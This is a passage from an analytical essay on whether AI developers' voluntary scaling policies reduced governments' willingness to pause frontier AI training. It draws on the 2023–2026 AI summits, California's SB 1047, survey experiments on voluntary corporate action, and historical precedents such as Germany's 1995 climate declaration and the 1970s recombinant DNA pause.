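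Newsom's stated reasons may not be his real ones, since a governor who vetoes a popular safety bill has little to gain from saying that he trusts technology companies. Wiener replied that the veto left companies building an extremely powerful technology with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", Legal Dive reported. The companies' promises may have made Newsom more comfortable with that result, but his veto message contains no evidence of this.

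### What would show that the promises lowered the ceiling?

The simplest conclusion from SB 1047 is that a pause had no chance. If Newsom refused to make developers write safety plans and accept audits, he would hardly have ordered them to stop training. The same reasoning applies to the Senate group, which recommended neither licensing nor compulsory tests, and to the three European governments. On this view, a pause went far beyond what politicians would accept, with or without scaling policies.

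Supporters of the preemption charge can reasonably reply that politicians judge a proposal partly by comparing it with the alternatives, and that by 2024 developers had made voluntary safety protocols very familiar. A compulsory protocol looks strict by comparison. If no company had offered a protocol, the moderate position might have been licensing or a cap on computing power, and a bill like SB 1047 might have been the least that lawmakers would accept. The veto would then show what was politically possible after scaling policies had made strict rules harder to pass.

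The reasons officials gave for rejecting regulation partly indicate whether scaling policies made a difference. The policies could have led officials to reject a law because companies already had the problem in hand. But Wissing and Newsom mostly gave other kinds of reasons, such as that a law would hurt innovation, help foreign competitors or regulate the technology itself. Those objections apply even more strongly to a pause, and several officials who dismissed the March letter had raised similar ones before any scaling policy existed. This is moderate evidence that governments were unlikely to take up a pause even without scaling policies.

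The reply is more convincing for licensing than for a pause. Scaling policies appeared after Blumenthal and Hawley proposed licensing and before the roadmap that left it out, so they could have contributed to the change. But the two documents came from different senators, and Schumer's group was already emphasising investment and American leadership before Anthropic published its policy. For scaling policies to explain the absence of a pause too, they would have to have reduced the strongest measure lawmakers would consider from a complete halt, not just from licensing, to a list of suggestions, but no leading senator had supported a halt before the policies appeared.

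Early drafts of SB 1047 and the AI Act could help show whether scaling policies displaced a pause. If an early draft halted training above some level and a later one required a safety protocol instead, that would be strong evidence that they did, especially if the sponsor cited companies' promises as the reason for the change. If the first drafts already required only protocols and tests, the sponsors may still have ruled out a halt because scaling policies offered an easier option, but showing this would require their notes or testimony.

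Private records would be useful for the same reason. An adviser to Newsom or Schumer might have recommended stronger measures and been told that the laboratories were already dealing with the problem. Interviews with legislative staff could also establish who had heard of scaling policies at all. If aides who knew the policies well were less open to a pause than aides who did not, and the two groups had been equally open to one before September 2023, the policies probably changed the first group's minds. If both groups raised the same objections, and had already raised them in the spring of 2023, the resistance to a pause predated the policies.

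## What the AI summits show

The AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, was governments' first good opportunity to agree on the pause requested in the March 2023 letter. British officials set the summit's aims, chose the guests and published summaries of the discussions, which provide a fairly full record of what the participants considered.

### What Britain planned for Bletchley

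The UK government published five objectives for its AI summit on 4 September, 15 days before Anthropic's scaling policy took effect. It wanted a shared understanding of the risks from the most powerful models, a process for international cooperation, measures that individual organisations should take, joint research on testing and standards, and a showcase of AI's benefits. None of these ruled out a pause, but ministers also said they wanted to discuss how companies could put risk-reduction measures into practice, which suggests they expected development to continue.

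The later planning papers support the same conclusion. The UK government's *Introduction to the AI Safety Summit* (2023) focused on misuse, for instance in biological or cyber attacks, and on loss of control over advanced systems. Officials welcomed other countries' work on voluntary measures that could start quickly and "on an interim basis". The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023), the official programme of 16 October, included a session on how developers should scale responsibly and another on national policy, including licensing, but did not mention a pause.

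A pause is also absent from the views that the UK government collected at two dozen events before the summit. Officials summarising these views included some that only one participant had expressed, though they warned that they could not include everything. Participants widely agreed that governments had to regulate AI, and supported the British approach of regulating outcomes instead of technologies, whereas a halt to training would regulate the technology itself.

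Campaigners had asked for much more. Soares (2023), a colleague of Bourgon's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, called for an indefinite pause on progress towards smarter-than-human AI in *Thoughts on the AI Safety Summit company policies*. He wanted governments to limit computing power, monitor advanced chips and halt the development of better ones. He also wanted independent experts to assess the risk from each laboratory, and asked what governments would do if the leading developers found they could not continue safely and smaller groups were close behind them.

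Soares called Britain's request for company safety policies "a fine step" that should not be the top priority, and thought it was good for companies to start naming the conditions under which they would pause. But he objected to developers scaling up by default unless something went wrong, and wanted them not to continue without a pressing reason.

The government could also hear such arguments from its own advisers. According to UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a ministerial statement of 19 September, the advisory board of the government's Frontier AI Taskforce included Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI scientist who had signed the March letter. It also included Paul Christiano, a defender of scaling policies whose organisation had developed the scheme for them. Ministers had advice from both and still left a pause off the programme.

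### A pause comes up once

A pause did come up on the first day. Josephine Teo, Singapore's communications minister, chaired a roundtable on losing control of AI. Its summary, in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023), suggests that restrictions on, "or potentially even a pause in, some aspects of frontier AI development" might be suitable while safety research continued. The participants added that such measures would depend on governments' ability to stop "bad actors" from evading them.

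The pause therefore reached the first step of traction, which is discussion by officials. The summary does not include who raised the idea or whether any government supported it, and Britain published the text as the summit's chair, not as its own policy. But people at an official meeting still mentioned a pause six weeks after the first scaling policy appeared, so the policies had not made the idea unmentionable.

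Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, chaired a separate session on scaling policies that day. Participants thought companies were making significant progress but needed to develop their policies further within "months, not years". They also agreed that company policies were "just the baseline" and did not replace the need for government standards and regulation. This is close to the opposite of what the preemption charge predicts.

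By the end of the second day, a pause was no longer among the proposals. The UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) lists eight more ambitious subjects for the next summits. Several participants suggested giving the existing voluntary commitments a legal basis "in due course". Some proposed requiring developers, in certain circumstances, to prove a model safe before deploying it. Others wanted governments to test models early in training.

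Requiring proof of safety would reverse the usual approach of a scaling policy, which lets a developer continue until a test reveals danger. It could have kept some models off the market for a long time. But the proposed "gates" applied before deployment, so a developer could have kept training models without passing them. The UK government's notes on the second day's ministerial discussions do not mention a pause either.

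Nobody recorded why the idea was dropped. Company leaders could have objected at the second day's smaller meeting of governments, companies and experts, or Teo's group may have had few supporters. Scaling policies could have made a pause easier to leave out, but the participants who drew up the list evidently wanted more than promises, since its first item was to turn them into law.

### What the countries signed

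Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government. They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and said the developers of these models had "a particularly strong responsibility" for safety. They encouraged the developers to be open about their plans to measure and control dangerous capabilities.

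The countries themselves promised research, cooperation and policies based on risk. They agreed that they should consider the importance of "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation, and that their approaches might differ with national circumstances. Under this wording, a country could license AI models, rely on voluntary codes or do very little. No country had to pass a law, and the signatories set no limit on training.

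A smaller group went further on 2 November. In the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed with ten companies to work together on testing the next generation of models before and after release. The United States took part, but China is not listed. So the UK did not get the two leading AI powers into the same agreement even on testing, a much smaller step than a pause.

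### Seoul: the companies promise to halt

Britain and South Korea hosted the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. Its best-known result was the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at first and four more joined later. The original group included the main American developers and Zhipu AI from China. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the following summit, in Paris, and to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable without adequate safeguards. If no safeguards could keep the risk below a threshold, the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

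On paper, this was a conditional pause for much of the industry. But each company set its own thresholds, with advice from its home government only where appropriate, and no government could punish a company that did not pause after crossing them.

Governments promised less. Leaders of ten countries and the EU supported more cooperation between the new AI safety institutes, which test models for governments. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed to work on identifying thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without safeguards, but they did not promise to stop anyone from crossing those thresholds. China sent representatives but did not sign the ministers' statement.

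At Bletchley, Teo's group discussed a pause that governments might enforce, but at Seoul only companies undertook to stop. This sequence fits the charge that scaling policies preempted a government pause better than anything else in the summit record, and a campaigner would understandably find it frustrating.

The summit record fits a milder charge even better, that voluntary commitments reduced the pressure for regulation. At Bletchley, several participants had wanted to put such commitments on a legal footing, but at Seoul the hosts collected more voluntary ones. These may well have weakened the push for the regulation those participants wanted. There was less pressure for a pause to begin with, because no government had publicly asked for one at Bletchley and it had already been dropped from the list for future summits. The ministers' decision to work on their own thresholds also suggests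 that they did not want to leave the matter entirely to companies.

### Paris, New Delhi and the missing British bill

France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and safety was a much smaller part of it. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and Britain refused. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not do enough to address national security.

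JD Vance, by then the American vice-president, told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. In March 2023 he had been one of the two senators most sympathetic to the pause letter, so he may be the clearest example of an official losing interest in caution. But he talked in Paris about growth, American leadership and the cost of rules, and did not argue that companies now had good safety policies.

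India's AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, moved further towards economic development. "Safe and trusted AI" was one of seven themes, which also included skills, science and access to computing power, and the summit did not produce a halt to training. Most leading developers had scaling policies by the time of the Paris and New Delhi summits, so neither can show what governments would have done without them. But the United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris statement even though it would not have stopped any training, which shows that a government could be far from accepting a pause for reasons unrelated to scaling policies.

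In February 2024 Britain's Conservative government published *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, its response to a consultation. In it, ministers noted that Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic all supported their approach, which relied on existing regulators and broad principles. Company cooperation therefore also helped ministers defend light regulation at home, although they cited the companies' approval of government policy, not the companies' own safety policies.

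Labour then won the July 2024 election with a manifesto promise of binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The King's Speech that month, which set out the new government's plans, referred to such legislation but did not name a bill. Ministers later put it off. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that they wanted to stay in line with the Trump administration, and in June that they had delayed regulation by at least another year to prepare a wider bill that would also cover copyright.

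The promised rules were much milder than a pause, and a governing party with a large majority had put them in its manifesto. If relations with Washington and a dispute over copyright could delay those rules, a moratorium on some of America's most valuable companies would have met far more resistance.

### Did ministers want voluntary measures first?

At Bletchley, ministers may have asked companies for safety policies because they already preferred voluntary measures. That would reverse the order assumed in the preemption charge, in which companies offered scaling policies and governments then lost interest in something stronger. If so, the policies were partly a result of the ministers' preference, and without them ministers would still have preferred voluntary measures and looked for another way to get them.

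A week before the summit, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak warned in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023) that AI might help terrorists build chemical or biological weapons, and that in extreme cases people might lose control of it. He quoted the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that leading developers had signed in May, then said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate".

He gave two reasons. The first was "a point of principle" that his government believed in innovation and would always presume in its favour. The second was that nobody could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. City A.M.'s *Rishi Sunak* reports that he gave the same reasons when journalists asked him about regulation after the speech.

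Sunak opposed early legislation even though he distrusted self-regulation. He complained that only the developers were testing the safety of AI, and said the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". His solution was an AI Safety Institute, where government scientists would examine new models. Both of his objections to legislation would also have applied to a pause, whatever companies had published.

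The company policies came out the next day. According to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*, six developers released the policies that Donelan had requested in September. The government's own list adds a seventh, Inflection. Donelan had asked about nine areas of safety, including "responsible capability scaling", the government's term for what a scaling policy does.

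The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) includes preparations for a pause in its list of practices, but stresses that the government is not "suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies".

The dates partly support the reverse explanation. Ministers set the objective of finding measures for individual organisations before Anthropic published its scaling policy, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind completed their frameworks only after Donelan's request. Matthew Gray, who reviewed the companies' answers with Soares, noted that only Anthropic's scaling policy had "shipped" by then. Most of what Britain received that week was answers to a questionnaire.

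Anthropic's own policy is harder to explain this way. *Our response to the UK Government's internal AI safety policy enquiries* (2023) reproduces answers that Anthropic sent on 5 October, more than two weeks after its policy took effect. Donelan made her request sometime in September, which leaves little time for it to have prompted such a detailed policy. Karnofsky and METR were also pitching the idea that year. The government's name for the practice closely resembles ARC Evals' "responsible scaling", so officials had probably borrowed the concept from its inventors, one of whom was advising the government's taskforce.

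Ministers and the designers of scaling policies probably influenced each other. Ministers wanted something companies could do without a law, and the designers gave them a specific version of it. The ministers' existing preference weakens the charge that scaling policies prevented a pause, but doesn't refute it, because a well-designed voluntary option can make such a preference easier to keep. If companies had offered only vague promises, some officials might have lost patience sooner.

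However, the government did not seem to need a very good option. Six of the nine areas it asked companies about covered things that many leading companies had already promised in July, and another two concerned misuse and training data. In the narrow version of the counterfactual, which removes only scaling policies, Donelan could still have asked about the other eight areas. Ministers also tolerated weak answers. In *AI safety policies*, Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the companies' answers with the 42 practices in the government's paper and found that the leading companies did not meet the standard. A week after the summit, the government still mentioned to Parliament its success in encouraging companies to publish.

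### What else could the host have announced?

Supporters of the charge can reasonably reply that Sunak had invited world leaders to a summit and needed a result. If companies had refused to cooperate, he would have had to find another result, perhaps a stronger one.

Four results were plausible enough to consider.

| Possible result | What the participants' positions allowed | Did it depend on willing companies? |
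|---|---|---|
| A declaration alone | 28 countries and the EU agreed to one, including China and the United States | No |
| Government testing institutes | Britain and the United States had announced institutes; ten countries and the EU agreed to cooperate on testing, without China | Yes, unless a law gave testers access |
| Talks on licensing | Licensing was on the programme; several participants wanted legal rules eventually; Britain did not want to hurry | No |
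| A pause | One roundtable raised it; no government is on record as supporting it | No, but governments would have had to enforce it |

Britain would have had the first result in any case. It could also have announced the scientific report on AI risks that Bengio was to lead, which required nothing from companies. The ministerial statement to the UK Parliament of 9 November lists the agreement on testing, investment in public expertise and the scientific report as the main measures, and mentions the company policies afterwards as part of the preparations. A summit without scaling policies would therefore have had almost the same successes to report.

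The wide version of the counterfactual, in which companies refuse to promise anything, makes more difference. Sunak boasted that companies had given Britain "privileged access to their models", and his institute depended on that access. At the close of the summit, the UK government quoted him calling the testing plan "a historic agreement". If companies had refused testing, he would have lost his most substantial result and had a stronger reason to legislate. The obvious remedy would have been a law requiring developers to submit their models for testing.

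Talks on licensing might also have gone further if companies had refused to offer scaling policies, because a refusal would have strengthened the supporters of licensing. Licensing was on the programme for the roundtable on national policy, but the published summary of that session refers only to regulation in general, so participants either did not discuss licensing much or did not agree on it. Even after a refusal, President Biden could not have committed Congress to a licensing system, and Sunak's objection to writing laws too early would still have applied.

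A pause would have depended most on the United States, because most of the leading developers were American. Biden's executive order of 30 October had let training continue. In a speech in London on the summit's first day, Vice-President Kamala Harris called the companies' voluntary commitments an initial step and asked for legislation that would improve safety "without stifling innovation". She plainly wanted more than voluntary promises, but she was asking for regulated development rather than a pause.

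China's position made agreement on a pause even less likely. Wu Zhaohui, its vice-minister for science and technology, told the summit that all countries had equal rights to develop and use AI. A halt at the level of GPT-4 might have suited Chinese developers for a while, because they were behind and could have caught up. That would have given American officials who shared Senator Rounds's fear of losing the lead a reason to oppose it.

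Even if every company had refused to offer a scaling policy, Sunak would still have had to persuade two rival powers to accept a pause that his own government had kept off the programme, and neither power had shown any interest in stopping. It would have been much easier to announce the declaration and the scientific report, and to promise compulsory testing if companies continued to refuse.

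## Experiments and precedents: does voluntary action by firms reduce demand for law?

Nobody can observe what governments would have done in autumn 2023 without scaling policies, but researchers can tell some people about a voluntary programme, tell others something different, and compare how strongly each group wants a law. Most of this work concerns the environment, because companies have made voluntary promises about pollution and waste for decades.

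### Why companies regulate themselves

A company that expects a strict law has a reason to offer something milder first. In *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, Egorov and Harstad model this formally, with a firm and a group of activists each waiting for the other to give in. The firm restrains itself to prevent or end a boycott if there is no regulator, and to preempt public regulation if there is one. When there is a regulator, activists use boycotts to make regulation more likely. According to the abstract of the published version, self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays.

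In this model, firms can preempt regulation only if a regulator might otherwise act. If no government would have considered a pause, AI developers could not have forestalled one, though they could still have forestalled a milder law, such as a licensing requirement.

Some companies may adopt expensive standards in the hope that the government will impose them on their rivals. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* (Dana and Nadler, 2019) mentions this possibility in its review of earlier research. Anthropic's stated hope that its policy would inspire policymakers is compatible with that motive.

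Voters may respond to company promises in a different way from regulators. Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, describes their reasoning with a short formula:

R = R(P(L), M(L))

L is how much people think companies already regulate themselves. P is how much good they expect from more government policy, and M is how much they think it would cost companies to do more. R, the demand for regulation, rises with P and falls with M. An increase in L reduces R in two ways. It lowers P because less of the problem seems to remain, and it raises M because companies have already made the cheap improvements.

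According to Kolcava, L depends on whether people expect the companies' measures to work and find the promises credible.

### An experiment with activists, citizens and officials

Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018), in *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, tested whether modest voluntary programmes reduce support for strict laws. They surveyed ordinary citizens, government officials, and environmental activists reached with help from the conservation group Audubon, asking about six environmental issues. Respondents rated their support for a strict rule, such as a ban on plastic packaging for food and drink, then read about a milder voluntary programme and rated the strict rule again.

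The researchers randomly varied each programme's breadth (whether half the industry joined or all of it) and its depth (how far it went beyond what the law required). In the packaging example, a shallow programme meant containers with 30% recycled content and a deep one meant 70% (Malhotra 2019, in a summary for Stanford's business school), which still fell far short of a ban.

Officials' support for strict rules began at 39 out of 100. It fell by 11 points when every firm took deep action and by 9 when every firm took shallow action. Programmes that covered half the industry had little effect. The share of firms taking part therefore mattered much more than how much each firm did, perhaps because, as Malhotra suggested, people see voluntary action as a substitute for law only when the whole industry takes part.

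In a follow-up, the researchers varied participation in smaller steps. Support fell by about 1 point when 55% of firms took part, 5 points at 75%, 8 points at 95% and 13 points at 100%. Adding the last 5% of firms reduced support by about as much as going from 55% to 75%, so a single firm's refusal to join can do a lot to maintain demand for a law.

When researchers ask people the same question twice, some may change their answer because they think they are supposed to. That could exaggerate the falls. But respondents who read about half-industry programmes also answered twice and barely changed their answers, so this effect can't explain why breadth made such a difference.

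### From opinion to policy

A fall of ten points matters only if it changes what a government does. To estimate whether it would, Malhotra and colleagues assigned each group a share of political power and averaged the groups' support, weighted by those shares. In their calculation, regulation passes if the average is above 50.

Before any voluntary action, support was 72 among activists, 50 among citizens and 39 among officials. If the three groups have equal power, the average is 54 and regulation wins. Broad but shallow action cuts the average to about 43, and regulation loses. The outcome is different if officials hold 70% of the power and the other two groups hold 15% each:

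| Who has power | Support before voluntary action | After broad, shallow action | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each group has a third | 54 | About 43 | Regulation wins before and loses after |
| Officials 70%, activists 15%, citizens 15% | About 46 | About 36 | Regulation loses both times |

When officials control the decision, voluntary action changes opinions but not the outcome, because regulation would have failed anyway. Officials need only half of the total power to have this control if activists and citizens split the rest equally.

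Malhotra reported that supporters of regulation prevailed in 68% of the possible divisions of power when companies did nothing, 16% after broad, shallow action, and 4% after broad, deep action. The 68% figure can be checked from the groups' positions. Citizens were at 50, on the line, so they hardly affected the result. Activists were 22 points above the line and officials were 11 below it, so regulation won whenever activists had more than half as much power as officials, which is true of about two-thirds of the possible divisions.

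The rule is crude because it treats officials as a single group with an average opinion, whereas a few undecided members can decide a close vote in a legislature. A fall of nine points among those members could defeat a bill even if officials held all the power. But that would require a bill that had come close to passing, and the main bills and frameworks of 2023 and 2024 did not contain a pause.

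### Would scaling policies have had the same effect?

The main difficulty in applying these results to scaling policies is that few companies had one. Of the seven companies that made the first White House commitments, only Anthropic (14%) had published a policy by September 2023. OpenAI's framework raised the share to 29% in December, and Google DeepMind's raised it to 43% in May 2024. Malhotra and colleagues found almost no effect when 55% of firms took part. If people think about AI as they do about plastic packaging, scaling policies probably did very little to reduce support for a pause in their first eight months.

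That changed at the Seoul summit later in May 2024, when all seven companies and others promised to have such policies. Most had not yet written them, but the experiment suggests that shallow promises can work almost as well as deep ones if everyone makes them. This supports Campos's prediction that officials would accept weak versions of scaling policies. It also means that if scaling policies reduced demand for law, they most likely did so in the second half of 2024. By then, American officials had been rejecting a pause for more than a year.

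Even at Seoul, the signatories did not include DeepSeek or Alibaba, two of China's strongest developers. An American official who thought mainly about domestic companies might still have seen an industry united behind safety. Officials who worried about China would have noticed the missing firms, but that worry would probably have made them oppose a pause anyway.

The White House commitments fit the experiment's successful case much better, because all seven companies made them at once and they required fairly little. The experiment therefore supports the wide version of the counterfactual more than the narrow one. If voluntary action did weaken demand for AI law in 2023, these earlier commitments are a more likely cause than Anthropic's policy.

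The power rule raises a further problem for the preemption charge. Nobody measured activists', citizens' and officials' support for a pause on the same scale, so any calculation needs guesses. Suppose support was 80 among activists and 57 among citizens, the percentage who backed a six-month pause in April 2023 when YouGov asked without giving arguments. If officials held 70% of the power, their support would have needed to reach about 42 for a pause to win. That is higher than the support officials in the experiment gave to strict environmental rules, and none of the officials who responded publicly to the March letter endorsed a pause.

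If every group had equal power, officials' support would have had to reach only 13. A ten-point fall in every group's support could then have defeated a pause that would otherwise have won. The charge is therefore much more plausible if the public and campaigners had real influence over AI policy than if officials mostly decided for themselves. Gilens and Page's findings suggest that the public had little influence.

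The experiment's results may not apply to AI for other reasons as well. Its respondents were told how many firms had joined and what they had promised, whereas most voters in 2023 had probably never heard of a scaling policy. The respondents also answered immediately, before any opponent could tell them that the programme was inadequate. The survey of officials was a pilot for CivicPulse, a panel that studies local government, and local officials would not have decided whether to halt AI training.

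The comparison between the strict rule and the voluntary programme may not carry over to AI either. Containers with 30% recycled content remove part of the waste that a ban would remove. If a pause is meant to prevent a catastrophe, partial protection may look much less satisfactory. But a scaling policy includes a promise to stop under certain conditions, which might make it seem a closer substitute for a pause than recycled plastic is for a packaging ban. We can't tell from the environmental results which effect would be stronger.

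### When company action increases support for law

Dana and Nadler, unlike Malhotra and colleagues, found that companies' announcements of changes can increase support for legislation, though the effect depends on a person's politics. Their two studies examined how people respond when companies adopt politically contested practices, such as sustainable forestry or selling cage-free eggs. Such action could lead people to see the problem as solved and lose interest in a law, or it could draw attention to the problem and make regulation seem more necessary. Dana and Nadler suggested that legislators could use companies' endorsements to win support for laws.

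These findings are compatible with those of Malhotra and colleagues because the laws were different. Dana and Nadler asked about laws requiring every company to do what some already did, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules much stricter than the companies' programmes. For example, a company that sells cage-free eggs shows that a cage-free law is practical without showing that eggs should be banned.

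Scaling policies may have made it easier to pass a law that requires developers to publish safety frameworks, while also making a complete halt look excessive. This is roughly what some designers of the policies wanted and some pause campaigners feared. It would also explain why California's legislature passed SB 1047 by a large majority three months after the Seoul summit while no leading official supported a pause. But officials' earlier objections to a pause explain that lack of support equally well, so the California vote is better evidence that the policies helped mild laws than that they harmed the case for a halt.

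Kolcava's own experiment found less of an effect in either direction. In late 2019 he surveyed 2,112 Swiss citizens about plastic waste or emissions from cars. One group read a neutral text. A second read about real voluntary measures, such as a promise by retailers to cut plastic packaging by at least 12,000 tonnes, almost 5% of Swiss households' plastic waste. A third read the same text as the second, followed by an accusation of greenwashing, or exaggerating how environmentally friendly a business is.

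On average, the description of voluntary measures did not significantly change support for a law to reduce the environmental damage. The accusation of greenwashing lowered people's ratings of the measures' effectiveness by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale, but it hardly changed support for the law. Both issues were already familiar in Switzerland, so respondents may have had settled views on them. A pause on AI was a much newer idea in 2023, and opinions about it may have been easier to change.

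Kolcava's results for subgroups support the preemption charge more than the average does. Respondents on the political left, and those who cared most about the environment, became less supportive of government action after reading about voluntary measures. Those on the right moved slightly the other way, though that change could be due to chance. If AI safety works similarly, scaling policies would have reduced support for government action most among people already worried about the technology, who were also the most likely to campaign for a pause. That matches Leahy and Alfour's complaint. However, Kolcava did not assign people their political views, so some other difference between the groups could explain the result.

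Credibility also seems to matter. In an earlier Swiss experiment, *Voluntary business initiatives can reduce public pressure for regulating firm behaviour abroad* (2021), Kolcava, Lukas Rudolph and Thomas Bernauer surveyed 1,564 people about a national referendum on how Swiss companies should behave abroad. About 60% supported state intervention. Self-regulation lowered that support, but only credible initiatives lowered it substantially.

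This seems to conflict with the finding that shallow programmes worked almost as well as deep ones. But a shallow programme can still be credible if people believe companies will do the little they have promised. Scaling policies required more trust because companies promised to take costly action later and ran the tests themselves.

### Who gets the credit?

Elected officials may also lose interest in a law if they expect somebody else to get the credit. In a 2018 working paper, *How Private Politics Alters Legislative Responsiveness*, Druckman and Valdes tested this with American state legislators in the summer of 2016. They emailed legislators in 48 states and received 663 responses, a rate of about 9%.

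Each legislator read an email from an imaginary constituent who wanted a minimum wage of $15 an hour. In one version, a campaign group was asking people to contact their representatives, and in another, to boycott companies. A typical legislator who read about contacting representatives had an 89% chance of expecting voters to give the legislature a fair amount or a lot of credit for a higher wage, compared with 73% for one who read about the boycott.

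The effect on action was smaller. Legislators in the first group had a 20% probability of being at least somewhat likely to sponsor a bill, compared with 15% in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both emails made legislators more likely to sponsor a bill than a third version that did not explain how the campaigners hoped to succeed. Republicans, who were less likely to favour the policy, became less willing to act when campaigners focused on companies.

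A boycott differs from a scaling policy because consumers impose it on a company. Still, much of the AI safety community was putting effort into what companies promised, so a senator could have concluded that a new law would earn little gratitude. The experiment suggests that this might have made Congress slightly less willing to act, but not that a legislator who wanted a halt would have dropped the idea because companies were already receiving attention.

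### What voters chose in 2026

Surveys about AI are closer to the subject, but they do not test scaling policies directly. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute asked 1,007 likely voters in the United States to choose between pairs of policies. The institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) calls the strictest option a "ban", but the question described a temporary prohibition on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, which is in effect a pause with no fixed end date.

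| First option | Chose it | Second option | Chose it | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI | 63% | No regulation | 17% | 20% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI | 21% | Mandatory safety standards | 66% | 13% |
| Mandatory safety standards | 78% | No regulation | 8% | 14% |
| Required government review of the most capable models | 65% | Voluntary review | 22% | 13% |
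| Government-led safety standards | 62% | Company-led standards | 24% | 14% |

Support for the ban was 42 points lower when the alternative was mandatory standards instead of no regulation. The institute concluded that voters who chose the ban were mostly objecting to having no rules. Many people who support a pause when a poll offers no other option may feel the same way.

A question about local data centres produced the same pattern with a smaller difference. When the alternative was data centres with no AI-specific rules, 57% of voters preferred a ban. When the alternative included compulsory protections, such as safety requirements and help for displaced workers, support for the identically worded ban fell to 38%. The protections covered jobs as well as safety, so the result does not show how much safety rules alone would have reduced support.

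These results support one part of the preemption charge, that support for a strict measure depends heavily on what else is available. But the alternative that voters preferred to the ban was mandatory. The institute did not test the charge directly, because it did not ask voters to choose between a ban and companies' voluntary policies. Fewer than a quarter of voters chose voluntary review or company-led standards when the institute offered them. Voters may distrust voluntary promises so much that they see them as little better than no regulation, in which case promises would not have drawn many of them away from a pause.

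Some voters who would reject having no rules seem willing to accept voluntary measures. Only 8% preferred no regulation to mandatory standards, whereas 22% preferred voluntary review to required review. The questions differed in other ways, so the 14-point gap does not measure the effect of a company's promise.

Question wording can also change how much the public seems to trust companies. In the Harris survey that Mark Penn cited in 2023, 62% of voters wanted the technology industry to lead AI regulation. In the AI Policy Institute's 2026 survey, the same percentage wanted the government to lead. Opinion may have shifted over three years, but differences between the two sponsors' questions could explain much of the contrast.

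An international study found a milder preference for government. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. They used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose between imaginary proposals whose features vary at random, so researchers can estimate how much each feature matters. Each proposal aimed at safety or innovation, came from governments or technology firms, and applied nationally or internationally.

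People were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that aimed at safety than one that aimed at innovation. Who wrote the rules changed that likelihood by only about 3 points. Respondents in China, Germany, Britain and the United States preferred that governments rather than firms write the rules. Brazilians leaned slightly towards firms, and Indians and South Africans had no clear preference.

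This finding is more favorable to the preemption charge than the American poll. If people care far more about safety than about who provides it, a convincing company policy could satisfy many of them. But trust in technology firms had no significant relationship with support for AI regulation in general. Wealthier and better-educated professionals also preferred government rules more strongly than other respondents did, and most senior officials and their advisers belong to that group.

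Lundgren and Tallberg asked about AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, not about training the most powerful models. In the workplace, where people are used to employers making the rules, respondents had no clear preference between governments and firms. They might have answered differently if asked about companies writing the rules for a technology that those companies described as a possible threat to humanity.

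### Germany's climate declaration

Some historical cases are clearer examples of companies replacing a law with a promise. On 10 March 1995, a few weeks before Berlin hosted the first United Nations conference on the new climate convention, German industry associations declared that they would try to cut their carbon dioxide emissions or energy use per unit of output by up to 20% from 1987 levels by 2005. Total emissions could still rise under this target if production grew.

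The government had been preparing an ordinance requiring companies to use more of their waste heat, and ministers had discussed a tax on energy or carbon dioxide. In return for the declaration, the government agreed to give voluntary action priority over such measures and shelved the ordinance. A year later, the associations strengthened the promise by moving the starting point to 1990 and accepting monitoring by an independent economic research institute.

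This is close to what the experiment by Malhotra and colleagues would predict. The declaration was broad, since it came from associations representing most of German industry, and it was fairly shallow. Critics argued that companies would have achieved much of the improvement anyway by modernising their factories, especially in the former East Germany. The declaration was still enough to stop a law the government had been developing.

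Germany was preparing a particular law, companies wanted to avoid it, and the government said openly that their promise was a reason to hold back. By contrast, no government is known to have drafted a halt to AI training in 2023 or 2024 and then withdrawn it because developers had published scaling policies.

The declaration did not keep law away permanently either. A new German government introduced energy tax increases in 1999, though with reduced rates for manufacturers, and the European Union's compulsory emissions trading system began in 2005. The promise delayed and softened regulation over about a decade. A delay of that length could matter much more for AI, because campaigners wanted a pause before developers built more dangerous systems. But the law that German companies displaced was a waste heat ordinance, which demanded far less than stopping production.

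### The pause on recombinant DNA research

Molecular biologists stopped part of their own work in the 1970s. They had learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some feared that this technique, called recombinant DNA, might create dangerous microbes. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments, including some that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or insert DNA from viruses that cause tumours in animals.

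Scientists generally complied. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them researchers, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the danger. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this approach into guidelines in June 1976. The guidelines prohibited some experiments and set four levels of physical containment for others. Researchers with NIH grants were required to follow them, but private companies were not.

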